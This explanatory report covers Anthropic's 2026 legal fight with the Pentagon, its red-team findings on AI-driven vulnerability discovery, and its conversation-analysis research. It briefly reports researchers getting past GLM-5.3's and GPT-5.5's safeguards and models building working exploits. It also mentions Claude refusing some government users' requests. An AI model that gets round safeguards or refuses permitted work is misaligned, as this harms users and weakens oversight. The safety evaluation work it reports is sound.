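On 9 March 2026, two days before it announced the Institute, Anthropic sued the US government in two courts. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had declared the company a risk to national security after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

### From contract talks to a blacklisting

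American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good relationship in those years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

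In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. For example, records that reveal little individually can expose a person's movements and friendships once software combines millions of them. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could resolve the objection about weapons,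 but they would make the one about surveillance more pressing. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable". He also said he had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

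At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the defence department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media, adding that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days the State Department, the Treasury and other agencies were removing Claude.

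Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It received the department's full written determination only on 19 March, according to the appeal brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington.

### What the designation does, and whom it binds

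A supply-chain risk designation lets the government shut a supplier out of its computer systems for fear of sabotage or spying. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the newer law, a company must take its challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post, before Lin in California.

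| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the sabotage | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What the law protects | national security systems | information technology that agencies buy |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | unlawful, 27 August 2026 | lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

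Neither law reaches as far as Hegseth's post did. The 2010 law keeps Anthropic from working as a contractor or subcontractor on the Pentagon's national security systems. It doesn't let the secretary control other agencies' purchases or make defence contractors cut all ties with a company. Justice Department lawyers accepted much of this in court, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, contractors could also use it to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade that. An aircraft maker could therefore keep using Claude in its civilian business but could not hire Anthropic to help build a targeting system.

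The 2018 law, the one that still applies, lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use that supplier. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Field reported that Anthropic told the court the measures put at least "hundreds of millions" of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, and several billion in the worst case. The range was wide because nobody knew how strictly the government would read Hegseth's post. The upper figure equalled a large part of everything Anthropic had earned from customers up to then. Anthropic also estimated in the California case that it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. More than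 a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts, and one partner had already replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic made these estimates as a party to the lawsuit. The government responded by citing news reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave the reports little weight because she had blocked the measures by then, and nobody could tell what effect the measures would have had.

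### The government's case and Anthropic's

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking in public, which the First Amendment forbids. It also said that it had no chance to respond before the blacklisting. It argued that Hegseth had gone beyond what the laws allow and had no good evidence. It did not claim a right to the Pentagon's business, and both sides accepted that the department may choose its suppliers.

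The government's main argument was that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. A supplier that forbids something the law permits puts its own judgement in place of theirs, and voters cannot remove it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing an incoming attack might not have time for that call. Lin described the same conversation as an offer by Anthropic to be flexible.

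The department also argued that it could not trust the software. Nobody can predict what a large language model will do by reading it line by line, because its behaviour comes from training, and Anthropic does the training. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable or change Claude during an operation. In court the government put more emphasis on the possibility that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery.

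That fear had some basis. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that was still under way.

Anthropic had answers to most of this, and Lin accepted them. Anthropic can't access, alter or switch off a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the model does not change by itself. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The refusals that the government cited most often came from the ordinary commercial Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

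The point about training is harder to dismiss, since no set of tests covers every situation that can arise in a war. But it applies to every AI company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals' products. Anthropic differed from those rivals in that it had refused the Pentagon's demands. It is debatable whether the refusal made the company less trustworthy. A company that writes its limits into a contract has less need to hide them in the software, though it has also shown that it cares enough about those limits to lose a customer over them.

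### The rulings

Lin sided with Anthropic first. On 26 March she blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

On 8 April, however, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to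 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in Washington, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who has since joined Anthropic, also filed a brief supporting the company.

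On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in her final judgment. She concluded, largely from officials' own words and conduct, that they had wanted to make a public example of the company. Michael's memo had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrust. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential three days before he declared it a danger. In April, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos Preview, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. Lin also found nothing in the government's records showing which milder measures it had considered. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers.

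The government told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's court win did not affect the case there, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 25 September the court upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. He pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, the tasks that Claude had refused, and the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. He also held that the company had received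 prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were judging different things. "Any person" is a much easier test to meet than "an adversary", and Katsas was ruling only on an exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, while Lin also had to rule on a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. They also read the same events differently, with Katsas seeing a supplier whose product might fail in a war and Lin seeing a vendor that the department had praised until the company went to the press.

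Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It objected in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

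The petition still seemed to be pending at the start of December. Until the court acts on it, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the wider bans.

### Was the Institute a response to the crisis?

Clark, who dated his own plans to November, told Field that the dispute had not "directly changed" the Institute's research agenda. The Institute's make-up supports his account. Only twelve days passed between Hegseth's post and the launch, enough time to write an announcement but hardly enough to combine three research teams and recruit a professor who needed leave from his university. The agenda that followed in May contains little that seems to respond to the Pentagon.

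In her order, Lin also called Heck Anthropic's "Head of Policy" when describing the meeting of 24 February. That meeting took place two weeks before the company announced that Heck was taking over the policy team from Clark. If Heck already had the job by then, the reshuffle came before the blacklisting. But Lin was writing in August and may have used the title Heck held at that point.

Clark's November date does not rule out that pressure from the Pentagon influenced the plan. The Pentagon had begun pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions that autumn, and Clark, as head of public policy, may well have known. But those talks were private and polite, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public in 2026. If the plan was made in November, it could not have been a response to the blacklisting, which nobody had yet threatened. The date rests on Clark's word,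 however, since Anthropic has not published anything from the time that would confirm it.

Press coverage suggested a link between the launch and the fight. The headline on Field's article put the launch "amid Pentagon blacklist fight", and Engadget's mentioned the new Washington office alongside the court battle, though Field did not claim that one had caused the other. At 11:15 p.m. on the day of the launch, Anthropic's lawyers filed their emergency motion to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The president had just called the company "out-of-control", and its customers were asking whether they could safely keep dealing with it. Anthropic chose the launch date, and news of an institute devoted to the public benefit was useful to the company that week.

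Clark openly acknowledged that such research has commercial value. "People tend to buy trust," he told Field, adding that much of what the Institute could produce would help businesses trust Anthropic. He was speaking generally about investment in safety, but the same reasoning gives the company a motive for launching when trust was scarce. He also said that the dispute "has affirmed" the decision to tell the public more, because it had revealed a "hunger" for a national conversation about AI.

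The evidence suggests that Anthropic planned the Institute before the blacklisting and would have launched it anyway. The dispute may have affected the launch date and how Anthropic presented the Institute, but no public evidence shows that it did. The dispute was also an early test of one of the Institute's founding questions, how society should help companies decide which values an AI system expresses. In this case, society's input came through a contract negotiation, a presidential order and conflicting rulings from two courts.

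The Frontier Red Team produces evidence for national security officials, among others, and the designation does not seem to have lost the Institute much of that audience. In April, while the lawsuits were still running, Anthropic was briefing senior officials from several agencies on what Mythos Preview could do.

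## What has the Frontier Red Team found about AI and security?

Much of the Frontier Red Team's published work is also about Mythos Preview, the model in those briefings. The team's main finding in 2026 is that AI now discovers software flaws much faster than people can fix them.

Red teaming means attacking your own side to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. To red-team an AI model, researchers give it a dangerous task under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a mock company network, and measure how far it gets. They want to know the worst a determined user could do with the model, which tests of ordinary use would not show.

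In a June 2025 study with Carnegie Mellon University, *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations*, the team found that general-purpose language models with a special toolkit carried out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers. Anthropic's *Claude Security* page also mentions hacking contests and work with US national laboratories on defending critical infrastructure.

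The team's results affect how Anthropic releases models. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the team tested it on open-source software and found more than 500 serious flaws that nobody had known about, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic released that model to the public. Two months later it gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, which could turn flaws into complete, working attacks without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Anthropic has since widened access, and in October it merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers, as Todd (2026) reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

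### The search of Firefox's code

Five days before the Institute's launch, the team published the results of Claude's search for security flaws in the code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team needed a harder test because Claude had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws. Claude first reproduced a high percentage of the flaws that people had found in old versions of Firefox. Because it might have read about those flaws in its training data, the researchers then had it search the current version, where any flaw it found had to be new.

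Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers confirmed it, and by the time they had filed a report, Claude had found fifty more ways to crash the program. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk, without checking each item. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files and the team submitted 112 reports. Of these, 22 concerned security vulnerabilities, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

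Mozilla's rating is better evidence than Anthropic's own would be, since a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its browser. Mozilla also said it had fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Most were ordinary defects rather than security holes.

The researchers then tested whether Claude could use the flaws it had found to attack Firefox. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it succeeded twice, and only in a test version of the browser without some of the usual protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but doubted it would last very long. That advantage lasted about a month, until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the new model, more than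 ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let organisations that look after critical software use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said at the launch that it aimed to give defenders "a durable advantage". By 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them as serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

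Outsiders can't check most of the ten thousand flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and just said "trust us". Anthropic responded to this kind of complaint in its May update, saying that publishing details of a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, but partners can still publish totals once they have released the fixes, as Mozilla did.

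Anthropic publishes the results of its own scan of open-source software on a public dashboard, which makes them easier to follow. In May the dashboard listed 23,019 findings from more than 1,000 projects, and by 2 November the count had reached 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). These findings are candidates, or suspected flaws of any severity, counted before a person has reviewed them, so the total is not comparable with the ten thousand serious flaws from the spring.

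One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since fixed it.

### How people confirm and repair a flaw

Anthropic passes each suspected flaw to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the people who maintain the project's code. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing details. If the maintainers release a fix sooner, it waits about 45 days from then, so that users have time to install it.

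For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but changing one word of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the earlier hash.

By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, or 94.2%, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were serious.

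The table shows how many flaws maintainers had fixed by each date. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May figures for reports and fixes.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
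| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share repaired has doubled, but only to about one in eight. Part of the increase occurred because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without review by an outside firm. Some of these are probably false alarms, so maintainers may have fixed a somewhat larger share of the real flaws.

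Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a far lower figure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 repairs, about 0.6% of all findings, and called this a "staggering failure". But nearly 33,000 of those findings had not reached any maintainer, so maintainers could have repaired them only if they or other researchers had found the same flaws independently. The count of 217 is also low because it comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which probably lists many repaired ones only as "disclosed" until their waiting period ends. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compared the critique with Anthropic's data and concluded that the critique rests partly on a misreading.

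Garrity wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more repairs since September, but the dashboard total that VulnCheck quoted in September was 421, which is 208 fewer than in November. His point about duplicates is stronger, since the ledger contained about 1,650 of them. Anthropic had withdrawn another 419 findings.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

Mythos Preview made it much cheaper to find software flaws but did little to help repair them. A company can find more flaws by running more copies of a model, but somebody who knows the program still has to understand each report, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a new version, which users then have to install.

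Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can repair five flaws a week and researchers report three, so there is no backlog. If AI then increases discoveries tenfold, as it did for some Glasswing partners, 30 reports arrive each week and the backlog grows by 25. After twelve weeks it reaches 300, which would take more than a year to clear even if no new reports arrived. A second team of volunteers would double the number of repairs, but a model that is better at finding flaws would only lengthen the queue.

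Anthropic has the same problem at an earlier step, because it finds candidate vulnerabilities faster than it reviews them. On 8 October it had over 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Less than four weeks later it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Some maintainers had already asked the company in the spring to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. They took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

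Waiting is also risky. By September, maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before hearing about them from Anthropic, according to VulnCheck. The maintainers or other researchers had found the same flaws, and an attacker could have found them too.

Companies that repair their own code move much faster. They have paid staff and don't need to coordinate with strangers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, included over five times as many patches as usual in one release.

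AI can also help write the repairs. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend that an AI system writing a repair should check that the original flaw is gone and that the program still works as intended. They also say maintainers should review its work as they would anyone else's, so human review still partly limits how fast flaws are fixed. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for computing, but the volunteers who maintain the software are mostly short of time.

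### The scanning service

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. Maintainers have to apply, and Anthropic favours established projects that many people depend on. Maintainers receive the reports immediately, without human review. *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

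The service shortens the queue at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to separate real flaws from false alarms. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's account, the curl project had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed nine.

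Three-quarters of the reports that curl had assessed were false alarms, though curl is only one project. The 94.2% confirmation rate comes from professionals who reviewed candidates for Anthropic, not from the maintainers who have to act on the reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who had asked for them. By November, it had cut its count of direct reports to 3,225 by removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so some maintainers had probably spent time on the same bug twice.

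### How the abilities spread to GLM-5.3

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start. The team's study of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), suggests the head start was about five months. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the files that make it work, and run it on their own computers. Z.ai announced it in August with access for selected security partners only, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had published the weights by early September.

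Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious users can do, though they acknowledged that defenders can use it too.

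Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its finding that Z.ai's free model is dangerous needs outside confirmation, and there is some. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment twelve days before Anthropic's and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model but behind the leading models. The delay also fits an earlier case, in which CAISI (2026) judged in July that Z.ai's previous model, from June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

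Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the alarm went too far. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and attackers seldom announce which software they used. The lack of publicly linked attacks is stronger evidence against predictions of immediate disaster than against Anthropic's claim that the model makes attacks easier.

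Open-weight models do have benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that they make some kinds of safety research possible, and that no provider can change or withdraw them once people depend on them. But this also means that a developer who discovers a weakness in the safeguards can't recall copies already released.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic has also tested Claude in the life sciences. In one test, Claude designed protein binders from scratch. These are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, and designing them is a key step in making some drugs. A specialist has historically needed weeks or months per target. In another test, Claude Opus 5 analysed the laboratory data that chemists use to check which compound they have made and how pure it is. Anthropic presented both tests as evidence that Claude can speed up research.

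These results are good news for medicine, but the Institute warns in its agenda that a system that gets better at biology also gets better at creating biological weapons. Designing a drug component doesn't show that Claude could help build a weapon, which requires other knowledge and a lot of laboratory skill. But if AI did help attackers, defence would be slower than in software, where maintainers can repair a serious flaw in two weeks. A new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before anyone benefits.

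### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In its agenda, Anthropic asked whether AI will "structurally benefit the attacker" in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and whether it will do the same in military command systems. Attackers might be ahead only for a few years, until defenders adapt, or they might have a structural advantage that adaptation can't remove.

An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, but a defender has to deal with all of them, including those in old devices that nobody updates. Attackers also don't have to wait for volunteers or worry about breaking a customer's system. Anthropic noted in the agenda that AI improves within months, while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond.

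Defenders have advantages too. They can search their code before releasing it, and they may get the best models first if labs restrict access. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who removes them faster than new code adds them will eventually have few left. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla has argued AI could end the era of zero-day flaws, which attackers can exploit before the developer knows about them. Anthropic expects AI to make software much more secure in the long run, but considers the present period dangerous because finding flaws is fast and fixing them is slow.

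The repair rates support the worry about the present, but it is less clear whether attackers are benefiting. Garrity tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. He takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that reporting flaws privately works, since maintainers could usually repair them before the details came out. The figure also doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws that Anthropic never saw.

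Government evaluators broadly confirm the team's account of what the models can do. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI, when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cautioned that the simulations lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Completing them therefore does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

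AISI's experts also found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request they tried. Closed models can therefore be vulnerable too, and Anthropic's finding that simple techniques failed against Claude doesn't show how well Claude would resist experts. AISI added that if hacking ability is a by-product of general progress in reasoning and coding, further increases in that ability could follow quickly.

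Other critics doubt that Mythos Preview was special. Schneier rejects the claim that it finds flaws better than other models do. Researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security firm Aisle says its own system beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, and in a way so does VulnCheck, so neither is neutral. If these critics are right, Anthropic deserves less credit for Mythos Preview, and restricting access to it gave less protection than the company hoped. But the danger would be greater, because many more people would already have tools that find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.

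## What has the Institute learned about how people use AI?

The Societal Impacts team wants to know how Claude changes the way its users think, work and relate to one another. So far the team has learned much more about how people use AI than about how it affects them.

### How Anthropic Insights works

People tell Claude things they would not want a stranger to read, so the team studies conversations through Anthropic Insights, a tool in which Claude reads them. The tool was called Clio until August 2026, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) first described it.

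Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the steps. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, such as what task the user is working on or whether Claude pushes back. Claude then reads a sample of conversations and answers every question for each one. Software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. Claude writes a short description of each group, and the tool drops or merges groups with too few conversations or users. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

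Suppose a woman asks Claude how to tell her manager that she is pregnant. If a researcher then asks Claude what advice the user wants, Claude might answer "how to share personal news at work". That answer would join many similar ones in a group about difficult conversations with employers. The researcher would learn the group's size but not that this woman is in it.

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from one set of results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Users still have to trust Anthropic with the conversations themselves, which stay on its servers.

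### What the tool misses

Because researchers can't read the conversations, they can't easily tell when Claude has misread one. The results also depend heavily on how they word the question. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic's example is that, when asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running.

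The tool also tends to exaggerate harm, partly because its instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. Claude might label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But the test covered only questions about a conversation's topic, not questions about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, which are harder to judge. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is.

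The tool also can't follow anyone over time, since each study draws a new random sample. It can count the students who ask Claude to write their essays but can't show whether they write worse a year later.

### What outside researchers found

The three outside groups that designed their own studies in 2026 had trouble with wording too. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked there produced misleading groupings when applied to Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed the results of one question from the data it gave the Oxford researchers because it suspected that Claude had misinterpreted the wording.

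Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, and Anthropic published the groups' early findings in August. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and users usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it.

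The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. It is unclear whether Claude's warmth or the users' positivity came first, since friendly users may also draw warmer replies. The study also depends on Claude's reading of people's emotions, which Anthropic's accuracy tests did not cover.

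METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much time programmers save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It measured how long tasks took and had Claude estimate how long they would have taken without AI. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study, which is reassuring, but they could still be consistently too high and so exaggerate the savings.

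Anthropic kept control of the data. It chose three groups of researchers it already knew, paid for the data runs and decided which results to share. It edited or withheld results covering about 3 to 4% of conversations in each study, mainly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but did not let it block findings for being inconvenient. Anthropic has published the results that the researchers received, so others can reanalyse them. None of the data came from business accounts or from companies that build products on Claude, so the studies probably miss much of Claude's use at work.

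### How much freedom users give AI agents

Three weeks before the Institute's launch, the team published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how closely people supervise AI agents. Part of it covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. The researchers measured turns, which run from a user's instruction until Claude stops working.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat. It rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models probably don't explain all of the increase. Users may also have come to trust Claude with more ambitious work.

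New Claude Code users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the difference may arise because people who dislike handing over control stop using Claude Code before their 750th session. The interruptions also weren't all supervision, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

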